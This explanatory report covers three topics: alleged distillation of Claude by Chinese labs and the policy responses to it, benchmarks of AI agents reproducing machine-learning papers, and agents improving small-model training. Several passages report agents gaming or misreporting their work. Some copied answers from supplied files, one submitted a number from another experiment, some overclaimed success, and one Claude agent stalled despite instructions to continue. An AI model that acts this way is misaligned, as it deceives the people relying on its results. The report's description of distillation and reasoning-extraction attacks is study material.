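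Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in these attributions, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But its post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax do not appear to have replied publicly. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the American response as a new round of technology controls motivated by unease about China's open models.

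The independent evidence is weak. Some Chinese models produce answers that identify them as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text. Epoch AI describes a method that compares the words and phrases different models overuse. The results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give them. Training on web pages that contain other models' answers can also produce these patterns, and DeepSeek says this happened with OpenAI's answers.

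In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went much further than Anthropic had. Their joint advisory added Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI) to the accused companies and called distillation the "critical core" of all six companies' model development.

Some of the details look wrong. The agencies list four Claude models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but all four came out after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but one of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't come out until September 2025. They also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3 (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*).

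### How much text the exchanges contained

Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens. Epoch AI's estimate for MiniMax assumes 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each:

10,000,000 × 10,000 = 100 billion tokens

This is 25 times the amount DeepSeek used for R1's students. With Anthropic's figure of 13 million exchanges, the total would be 130 billion tokens. Lambert estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange, and thought this could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion tokens of worked examples, and Lambert considered ten times as many a reasonable next step.

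On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, less than DeepSeek used to train smaller models on R1's outputs. Lambert expected the effect on DeepSeek's next model to be negligible, and suspected that a small team had been running an experiment. DeepSeek may also have used other American models, or used Claude in ways that Anthropic didn't notice.

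The length of an exchange is the weakest part of all these estimates. When a model works as an agent, much of an exchange can be code files and earlier messages that the customer resends each time, so Claude's new text could total far less than 100 billion tokens. More text also isn't always better. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a teacher model's outputs make the student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

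### What a student can't learn from the answers

A student model learns how the teacher behaves on the sampled tasks. CNAS points out that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. But Claude's answers don't contain its pretraining text, the settings Anthropic used or a list of failed experiments. The o1-mini solutions that the Shanghai group trained on also lacked this kind of information.

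Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was allegedly collecting answers from an older one, and MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The answers it already had could help it catch up with the old model, but it had to collect more to copy the new model's abilities.

Lambert's main argument is that the best models need large-scale reinforcement learning, which a lab has to do for itself. The GRPO formula, for example, depends on the model's own probabilities for answers it wrote itself, so a lab can't simply substitute answers from Claude. Writing these answers takes most of the computation. The lab also needs training environments, which are sets of tasks with software that lets the model attempt them and checks the results.

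In his later article, Lambert says distillation comes mainly before this stage. A lab collects good answers to perhaps a million prompts and trains on them, so that its model starts out with some ability to reason. This helps most in an area that is new to the lab, such as advanced physics problems. The lab then has to produce and filter more examples and do extensive reinforcement learning before its model can approach Kimi K3. He thinks distillation contributes less and less of a model's final performance as labs spend more on reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise calls it a good way to start teaching a model to reason, but not the main cause of Chinese labs' progress.

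A rival's model can also help with reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria, and a lab can use such grades as rewards. Labs can also ask Claude to write thousands of training tasks, which form part of a training environment. Lambert replies that grading by models is messy, that the strongest models cost too much to use this way, and that DeepSeek used Claude only on a small scale. Still, Claude can evidently help a lab build a training set-up, even if it can't supply Anthropic's own.

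Lambert also argues that a student model can overtake its teacher. Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Claude Opus, a larger model in the same family, and he thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet from versions of Opus. A smaller model is often a better teacher than the strongest one, and the developers of Olmo and OpenThoughts, two open projects, have struggled to switch to stronger teachers.

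### Performance outside the benchmarks

A lab that samples a rival's answers to test-like questions can raise its model's test scores without improving the model as much at other tasks. Epoch AI thinks distilled models may be especially prone to this. Its example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which it says OpenAI distilled from larger ones. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse at recalling facts.

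But small models can store fewer facts however a company trains them, so this doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. R1's students have the same limitation. Open-weight models also fell further behind when Artificial Analysis moved its index to mostly private tests. Distilling answers to familiar kinds of question could explain that, but so could tuning models to public tests without using Claude. The evidence supports some caution about distilled models' benchmark scores, but nobody seems to have compared two otherwise identical models, one distilled and one not, on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks.

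### How companies and governments responded

In February, Anthropic said it was building tools to detect distillation, sharing technical evidence with other companies and tightening checks on some types of accounts. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. These methods restricted access to Claude's reasoning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

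OpenAI also focused on reasoning in its November statement, *Combatting adversarial distillation*. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks. Students that saw the teacher model's exact reasoning did better than those that saw only summaries. In another test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that users pay for this reasoning and need it in order to notice when an agent is going wrong.

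The US government has mostly issued warnings. In April, the White House science office released a memorandum on distillation that ordered officials to share intelligence with AI companies, but it wasn't binding and announced no sanctions, according to The Next Web. The office conceded that foreign developers can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models through distillation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). It warned of cheaper products that appear to match those models on some benchmarks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

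The day before, a House committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require assessments of model extraction, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). It had apparently not passed by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to adopt it. A separate bill from October would have the US standards agency, NIST, write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

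Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its export blacklist, for distillation. Zhipu was already on the list. Martindale (2026) reported in September, in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities taken from American models. They recommended penalizing illicit extraction.

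The new safeguards could help show how much distillation matters. If it is the core of Chinese developers' work, as the three agencies believe, models trained after October should fall noticeably further behind. According to the newsletter Interconnected, the setback is likely to be only temporary, worst for independent labs and milder for large technology companies such as ByteDance that have plenty of their own data. By early December, too little time had passed to tell, and the labs may still be using data they collected earlier.

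## AI agents that rebuild machine learning papers

An AI agent is a language model that can read a paper, install software, write code and run experiments. Whether it can rebuild a method depends on what the authors published, what it learned in training and how carefully it works. Researchers have given agents materials ranging from complete, working code to the text of the paper alone. The best scores range from 100% with working code to about 15% without code, though the tests also used different papers and models.

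### Rerunning code that already works

CORE-Bench, which researchers at Princeton University published in 2024, gives agents the most help. Its papers come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. The agent gets each paper's code and data, and must run the code and answer questions about the results. At the hardest level, it also gets the README file, a short guide to the code, but no instructions for setting up the right software. Much of the work is therefore installing old programs and working out which script produces which result. In the original study, the best agent used GPT-4o and solved 21% of the hardest tasks.

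In December 2025, CORE-Bench's developers declared the benchmark solved. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini had tested Claude Opus 4.5 on it using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the model came close to a perfect score after a few corrections to the grading.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked whether such scores were genuine. They read the agents' logs and found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Usually, one of the supplied files already contained the answer, so an agent could copy it without running anything. They repaired or removed these tasks and added ten new ones. The best agent solved all 39 tasks in the new version and several others solved 38, so shortcuts don't explain the high scores. Agents also did well on 19 tasks drawn mostly from engineering and physics.

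But all this code was already known to run. The developers took the papers from Code Ocean, a site that hosts research code in ready-to-run packages, and left out any whose results they couldn't reproduce. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls this a "clear selection bias".

The scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, also made a large difference. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the new tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but only 51% in CORE-Agent, the scaffold from the original study. When a paper's code fails, an agent can repair it or write its own version. Nadgir and colleagues found that agents got the right answer 95% of the time after a repair and 68% of the time after a rewrite. Agents in Codex chose repairs much more often than agents in CORE-Agent.

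In one task, a program crashed because the path to the agent's working folder was longer than the operating system allowed for a certain kind of connection. GPT-5.4 in Codex traced the crash to this limit and changed one setting. No author could have warned readers about the long path, since it existed only on the agent's computer. An agent that can solve such problems needs less help from the people who wrote the code. When the same model ran in CORE-Agent, it found the data folder empty because of broken links, searched the web for the paper's published result, and submitted a number from a different experiment.

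Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small trial to see how much time an agent saves. Five of them tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 machine learning and social science papers. They used GPT-5.4 in 25 of the 50 sessions and no AI in the other 25. Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The real difference is probably larger, because five sessions without the agent hit the three-hour limit and no session with it did.

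In 19 of its 25 sessions, the agent did all the work after a person started it, so the trial mostly compared a person with an agent working alone. On four papers, the agent got past missing or broken files that had stopped the person. But the participants also ran the study, and they had no independently confirmed results to check the answers against.

### From missing functions to missing code

AutoExperiment, a 2025 benchmark, removes up to five functions (self-contained blocks of a program) from working code for four papers. The agent has to rewrite them from the paper's description and then reproduce the result. Success rates fell rapidly as more functions were removed. Agents that could run and correct their code did better than those that had to write it in one go.

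Each paper appears with different amounts of its code, so differences between papers can't explain the fall. But four papers is a very small sample, and an agent can infer a good deal about the missing parts from the code that remains. For instance, it can see what a deleted function takes as input and what the rest of the program needs it to return.

In September 2026, Salunkhe and colleagues published RECLAIM, a benchmark of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, including some whose authors had released little or nothing besides the paper. For each paper, they chose in advance one result for the agent to reproduce, taken from the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the main claim. For a paper on SharpZO, a method for adapting an image-recognition model, the agent had to reach 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images, within a stated tolerance.

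The agent got the text of the paper, any supplement, links to whatever the authors had released, and the target number, but had to find the right settings itself. Each paper had a computing budget of up to 96 hours on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, then graded the attempt from the logs and output files, treating the agent's own report as unproven. Three people also graded the attempts without seeing the model's scores, and their verdicts mostly matched the model's.

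These are the results by what the authors had released:

| Released by the authors | Share of NeurIPS 2025 papers | Papers in the test | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 33% | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | 44% | 33 | 27% |
| No code, but the data are public | 13% | 33 | 15% |

The other 10% of papers either had no experiments or depended on something that outsiders couldn't get. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced the largest share of papers in the first two groups. Muse Spark 1.2 did best in the third, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 12%. If each group counts in proportion to its share of the conference, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have reproduced about 30% of the papers that an agent could attempt. This estimate is probably too high for the whole conference, because Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers whose chosen experiment needed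 more than 96 GPU-hours.

Salunkhe and colleagues tested only four models, including Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and a DeepSeek model. None was among the strongest available, and they left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. Even a later version of the DeepSeek model was far behind the leaders on the Intelligence Index in November. Each agent also had only one attempt at each paper. Better models would very likely reproduce more than 41%, so the comparison between the three groups is more informative than the rates.

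Missing code did more harm than missing weights. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the drop from 41% to 27% could easily be chance, and the other three agents did about equally well in the first two groups. But every agent did worst without code. Together, the four agents succeeded in 60 of 268 attempts (22%) with code and 13 of 132 (10%) without it.

### Unused budgets and unchecked rewrites

The agents rarely ran out of computing time. Altogether they used 1,888 of the 10,208 GPU-hours available, and the average failed attempt used 29% of its budget. On the twelve papers with the largest budgets, they used 6% of that time and succeeded once in 48 attempts. An attempt cost about $12 on average, including GPU time, or $66 for each confirmed success.

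Salunkhe and colleagues used a language model to label the main outcome of each attempt:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Ran the right experiment, but the number was outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Rewrote the method without checking any part against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model or file | 38 |
| Failed before getting any number | 31 |
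| Couldn't build or install the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Copied a number that came with the authors' files | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

The grader confirmed 73 successes, one more than the table shows, because one of them carries a different label.

The most common mistake was rebuilding a method without checking it, and 38 of the 63 cases involved papers without code. An agent that writes a whole method and runs it once is unlikely to notice if one line is wrong. When successful agents had to rebuild part of a method, they checked that part against a number in the paper before running the full experiment. When the authors' main program was available, they generally ran it instead of writing their own. If they had to patch it, they said so and showed that the patch didn't affect the result.

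Stronger agents made fewer unchecked rewrites than weaker ones but were just as likely to measure the wrong file. The second error was partly the original researchers' fault, because for seven papers they released a configuration file or model description with a setting that differed from the one in the paper.

Agents were also poor judges of whether they had succeeded. Of the 128 successes they claimed, 43 came from MiniMax-M2.7, but the grader confirmed only ten of its attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 successes and had 27. Nadgir and colleagues also found agents underconfident on CORE-Bench, where in one set of trials they passed 93% of the tasks but put their average confidence at 32%. A company that automates this work would therefore need an independent way to tell which results to trust.

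### Releases that don't produce the published results

The RECLAIM table lists a paper as having code if an agent could download the code, even if it was incomplete. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues looked more closely at 100 randomly chosen papers from the same conference. Their agent, AuditOwl, tried to match each result in a paper with the code that produced it. Of these papers, 87 had code, but only eight had code that AuditOwl could match to every result it traced.

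AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies in those 87 papers. Most were missing code or differences between the method described in the paper and the one in the code. Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the reports and judged only 1.7% of them wrong, though they thought some others were trivial. So a replicator who has both the paper and the code may still lack something, and may have to decide which is correct when the two differ.

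The most highly selected papers did no better in an audit by SAI, an American research-review company that Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago co-founded. In July 2026, SAI used AI agents to check all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for oral presentation from nearly 24,000 submissions. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI completed full runs for 105 papers. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in only eight. 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026), also in Chinese, gives the same two counts but out of 92 papers with at least five testable claims, so the share of papers above 80% is 7.6% on the first account and 8.7% on the second.

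Some of the causes were ordinary gaps, such as missing files and software that no longer worked. Others were more serious. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the version its authors released trained 6.31%. Another paper had a table of results for a model that was not in its code. Four papers relied on models that their makers have since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments, even with the authors' help.

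SAI has a commercial interest in showing that papers need more checking. An agent's failure to reproduce a claim also doesn't prove that the claim is false. 机器之心 reports that the median cost of fully reproducing one of the papers was about $8,900, and that 17 of them cost more than $100,000 each.

### Working from the paper alone

OpenAI's PaperBench, released in April 2025, tests whether agents can replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024 from scratch, without access to the authors' code. A language model scored the attempts on thousands of small requirements that OpenAI had drawn up with the papers' authors. The best agent in the main comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI also tested people who had or were studying for machine learning doctorates. Their best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

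Those models are long out of date, but one result from PaperBench is still useful. Many agents stopped early, either because they treated the work as complete or because they met a problem they couldn't solve. When OpenAI changed the scaffold so that o1 couldn't stop early and had to work in small steps, its average score on the same 20 papers rose from 13.2% to 24.4%.

The company Inherent has since tried to train better habits into an agent. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) describes the agent, Faraday, and Replica, a collection of 310 tasks drawn from 100 well-known papers. For each task, the developers black out a graph of results in a paper, and the agent has to recreate it within one hour, using a seventh of a GPU. Many of the original experiments were far larger than this allows, so the agent often has to devise a smaller one that still tests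 the paper's claim.

Faraday started as Qwen3.6-27B, one of the four models in RECLAIM. It can pass programming work to Codex with GPT-5.5, which Falck and colleagues suppose to have about 5 trillion parameters to Faraday's 27 billion. They trained it in these steps:

1. Faraday attempted one of 242 training tasks, all from machine learning papers.
2. Another model had already written a marking guide for the task without seeing the original graph, so that it would reflect the paper's claim instead of details such as the range of the axes.
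3. A GPT-5.5 agent inspected the graph, the code and the record of Faraday's work, and compared the graph with the original. It gave marks for the match between the graphs, support for the claim, faithfulness to the method, use of the computing budget and honesty.
4. A version of GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1, made the more successful behaviour more likely. The judge also estimated how much each of Faraday's steps had contributed, so that a good step in a poor attempt could still count.

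Faraday scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine learning tasks like those in its training. It also did so on 60% of tasks from papers that apply AI to the sciences, which its training had left out. Across all the science tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

The judging agent that awarded these marks had also rewarded Faraday in training, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce what it rewards. Falck and colleagues asked 20 researchers who had or were studying for doctorates to rank attempts by different agents. The researchers preferred Faraday's attempts in cases where the judging agent had also rated them higher. That supports the judging agent's verdict in those cases, but it is weaker evidence that Faraday is better overall.

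Still, Faraday's advantage over Claude and GPT-5.5 came from practice in deciding what to try, since all three had the same papers and Faraday used GPT-5.5 to write its code. Falck and colleagues tried to close the gap by rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions, but this helped only a little. Polanyi's medical student likewise needed practice as well as a textbook. According to Falck and colleagues, Faraday was more likely to build the mechanism a paper describes and less likely to type in the expected output or take a shortcut that made its results look good.

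### Two thousand ICML papers in 19 days

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, invited anyone with a coding agent to test papers from that year's ICML. The event, ICML 2026 Open Reproductions, ended on 2 August. Hugging Face's guide for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, told them to attempt an independent reproduction even if a paper had no code, data or trained model. The agents had to record their commands and results in a public logbook, which a language model then judged claim by claim.

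In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, written for Hugging Face, Abid reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers, and every claim in 12% (266 papers). It found at least one claim false or contested in 23%. Many other tests were inconclusive, often because the authors had released too little or the participant had run too small an experiment.

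Some of the falsifications turned out to be wrong. The organisers went back over every claim that an agent said it had disproved, and their review overturned some of these verdicts. Other findings held up:

- One theorem about robustness contained an error.
- Some claims failed only in longer experiments than the original authors had run.
- One paper gave a formula for its loss that differed from the loss in its code.
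- Padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long, had distorted a set of test scores.

Several authors confirmed the problems and started to correct their papers. The difference between the formula and the code would mislead someone who had only the paper.

The scoring may have encouraged hasty work. Hugging Face (2026) awarded two points for fully reproducing a claim, two for fully disproving it and one for a small-scale test. The two leading participants each submitted more than 350 logbooks, about 19 a day, and are unlikely to have checked them all closely.

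In a discussion with the runner-up, ProCreations, a commenter counted 405 claims that the same judge had marked as verified in one logbook and false in another. One was a mathematical statement about values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested 2/3 and found the statement false there. Another participant's agent tested smaller values, dismissed a poor result at 0.66 as slow convergence and reported that the claim was true. The judge graded each logbook on its own evidence, so neither verdict settled whether the paper was right.

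Other entries hardly tested their papers. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, chose a paper about making language models run faster and measured how many of ten mathematics problems Claude Haiku 4.5 could solve, but labelled this a small-scale substitute. The challenge is better evidence about which kinds of error agents can find than about what share of ICML papers is sound.

### Missing details or careless agents

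An agent may fail because the authors left out something essential or because the agent did the work badly. Much of the evidence points to bad work. In the first RECLAIM group, the authors had released code, data and weights, and Salunkhe and colleagues had checked that these were available, but the best agent still failed on 20 of 34 papers. The agents usually stopped with plenty of computing time left. A different scaffold nearly doubled o1's score on PaperBench, and training improved Faraday, although the papers were unchanged.

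The RECLAIM counts give a rough estimate of how missing code affects an agent's chance of matching a paper's result. Agents carried out the right experiment in 121 of 268 attempts (45%) when they had the authors' code, but in only 28 of 132 (21%) when they didn't. Among the attempts that carried out the right experiment, half produced a result within the tolerance when agents had the code, and nearly half did when they didn't.

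So the agents without code mostly failed before a setting missing from the paper could have spoiled their results. They ran the wrong experiment or never checked what they had written. If unpublished detail had been the main obstacle, more of them would probably have followed the paper faithfully and still got the wrong number. But there were only 28 attempts, and they probably involved the clearest papers. A vague description can also lead an agent to run the wrong experiment, and then what looks like a careless mistake is partly the authors' fault.

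Papers leave out things that agents need. Salunkhe and colleagues could take the necessary computing time directly from the paper for only 20 of their 100 experiments, and had to estimate the rest. Papers also contain errors. 程 describes a checker built on GPT-5 that flagged an average of 5.9 objective errors per NeurIPS paper in 2025, up from 3.8 in 2021. Across the whole sample, which included other conferences and journals, just over half of the flagged errors were in mathematics and formulas. The checker may be wrong about some of these, but an agent that copies a mistaken formula will fail even if the rest of its work is sound.

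RECLAIM does not compare its agents with a skilled person attempting the same papers on the same computers, so nobody can say how many of its 76 near misses came from the agents, from random variation or from errors in the original results. Raff's higher success rate by hand is not a fair comparison, because he chose the methods himself and often spent weeks or months on them.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original data and a description of the methods from social-science papers, but withheld the code and results. Their system compares every number in the agent's tables with the original and traces each difference to its cause. Such checks are easier in social science, where an analysis often takes minutes on an ordinary computer, than in machine learning, where a single check may require another training run.

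### Code that the agent has seen before

High scores can also mislead because a model may have been trained on a paper's released code. All four RECLAIM models came out after the papers they were tested on, and the grader counts a fix memorised from the released code as a success. Salunkhe and colleagues expect this to inflate the rates for papers with code. The risk is lower for papers without code, which had no official version to memorise. Memorisation could therefore explain part of the gap between 41% and 15%, but probably not much of it, since the agents in the first group were given the code anyway.

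Replica is more exposed to memorization. Falck and colleagues chose famous papers, some decades old, and allowed the agents to use the internet. A model could have seen the blacked-out graph, or someone else's program for producing it, many times. Faraday's improvement over the original Qwen model is harder to explain by memorization, particularly on the science papers, because both models were trained on the same text before Faraday's extra training began.

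The ICML 2026 papers were so new that many of the agents could not have seen them in training. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, came out about seven months before the paper JIghomena tested it on. But the event's verdicts were too unreliable to show how much worse agents do on unfamiliar work.

Memorizing one paper's code is different from learning how such code is usually written. A model trained on thousands of programs has learned which learning rates people commonly use, how they prepare images and what they tend to leave out of a methods section. It can use this knowledge to fill gaps in a paper, as experienced researchers legitimately do. To measure this ability separately from memorization, researchers need papers that appeared after the model's training ended and whose authors released no code. Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM so that others can rebuild it each year from the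 latest conferences, which should supply a few dozen suitable papers each time.

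## AI agents that improve model training

A lab's researchers have to improve on published results, while an agent reproducing a paper only has to match them. The researchers can't look up in a paper which change will bring the improvement. Some tests of agents on this kind of work use a contest for training a small language model, in which a program can score every attempt. Others give agents research questions that have no automatic score, and agents have done much worse on these.

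### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest run by the researcher Keller Jordan, people compete to train a small language model in the least time. The starting model has 124 million parameters. Entrants use eight H100 GPUs and must reach a loss of 3.28 on web text that the model hasn't seen. Bakouch (2026) explains in *the era of (auto) research* that they can change almost anything except the data. Every record comes with its code, so the next entrant can build on it. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

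One of the earliest records introduced Muon, a new optimizer. The parameters in each layer of a model form matrices (grids of numbers), and so do the adjustments that training calculates for them. An ordinary adjustment is strong in a few directions and weak in most others. Muon evens out these strengths, so that the model also learns from the weak directions. It first shrinks the matrix until no strength is greater than 1, then repeats this step several times:

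X ← 2X − 1.5 (XXᵀ)X + 0.5 (XXᵀ)²X

Here X is the matrix of adjustments and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. Each repetition changes the strength s of every direction to 2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵. Over five repetitions, a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.20, 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and then 1.00, while a strength of 1 stays the same. Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI later used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger than the contest's model.

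Other records needed no new idea. One contestant sped up training 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool that lets a model skip unnecessary comparisons between distant tokens. The hard part was knowing that the tool existed and fitting it into the code.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned 19 of the records into tests for agents. The agent got the code for one record and had to match the speed of the next. In some versions it had to find the improvement by itself, and in others it got a hint in the form of pseudocode (an outline of the program), a description in words or a short paper. Even with detailed hints, the best agents recovered less than half of the human speed-up. The hints gave away the idea, but the agents lacked the skill to turn it into faster code. These were the models of early 2025, however, and the contest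 has since become much easier for agents.

### Two weeks of agents on the optimizer track

A newer version of the contest counts training steps instead of minutes, and entrants can change only the optimizer and a few related settings. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for AI research, ran two agents on it for two weeks in the spring of 2026: GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. The agents completed about 10,000 training runs, using around 14,000 GPU-hours.

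The standard version of Muon needed 3,500 steps, and the best public record when the agents started was 3,225, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. Human contestants lowered the record to 2,990 while the agents were working. Both agents beat that, Claude with 2,930 steps and Codex with 2,950.

The agents owed much of this progress to other contestants. Claude's final version relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had published. Claude found it only because Prime Intellect had to restart the agent, which then looked at the latest public entries. Neither agent checked them regularly. When Prime Intellect ran a session in which every idea had to pass a novelty check, the agents failed to improve on the baseline. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) concludes that the agents were very good at tuning and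 combining methods but needed human records to keep improving.

The agents also made mistakes that an experienced researcher would probably avoid. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without adjusting the learning rate, and rejected it when it did badly. They kept adding components and seldom checked whether the old ones still helped. Codex stopped some runs before the learning rate had come down, which is when much of the improvement appears. Claude repeatedly wrote that it had run out of options and waited for instructions, although it had been told to keep going. It spent about 22 hours of its first session this way. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in around 100 times, mostly to see what an agent was doing.

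### The same contest without the internet

In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported a larger test, with 153 runs by 18 models. This time the agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up other contestants' entries. They got the training code, a rulebook and the information that a better method existed. To claim a record, an agent had to train its version eight times from fixed random seeds and reach an average loss slightly below 3.28. Under this rule the starting code needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry claimed 2,600. These are some of the results:

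| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days of work | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 is probably smaller than it looks. After a day they were 35 steps apart, less than the typical difference of about 54 between two runs of the same model, and Fable 5 then worked three times as long. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is too big to be due to chance.

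GPT-5.5 did better when it could read others' work. It reached 2,950 in the spring, when it had access to public records and another agent's notes, but only 3,234 without them (lower is better). It also had far more time in the spring, so the difference isn't all due to what it could read.

Most of the models had similar ideas, but the better ones ran more careful experiments. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. The strongest models repeated borderline tests with several seeds and went back to rejected ideas after changing other parts of the method. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together.

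In 42 of roughly 100 agent runs, the agent also discovered that training losses vary much less between runs with the same seed than between runs with different seeds, which Prime Intellect had deliberately left out of the contest's rulebook. Same-seed losses still differ slightly because GPUs don't add numbers in exactly the same order every time. An agent that knows this can compare two methods on the same seed and detect a small improvement without extra training runs. This is the kind of practical detail that papers omit, and the agents recovered it by experiment. A larger group of 62 agent runs, in which the agent at least measured the noise instead of trusting the rulebook's estimate, was concentrated near the top of the results.

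None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect isn't sure whether this is a limit of the models or of the contest, which rewards many small gains. Prime Intellect also mentions a similar test by the company Intology, in which agents did worse. Given 2.7 days and no internet, they recovered less than a tenth of five months of human progress.

### Choosing the next experiment

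Research taste often means skill at choosing what to try and deciding what the result means. In the speedrun, taste is hard to separate from programming skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated them by giving every participant the same programmer.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new tasks, such as selecting training text or fine-tuning a model. The participant, a person or a model, describes an experiment in words. A separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then writes the code, runs it on one GPU and reports the result. The process repeats until the experiments have used 40 GPU-hours or 120 hours have passed. They recruited 24 experts who had worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each to read up on the field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for judging the models.

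The main measure is how much computation a participant needs to reach a given score:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed / GPU-hours the model needed

The comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach that score and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert attempt. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. So the recent acceleration is mainly in how soon a model reaches an expert's score, and much less in how far it exceeds that score.

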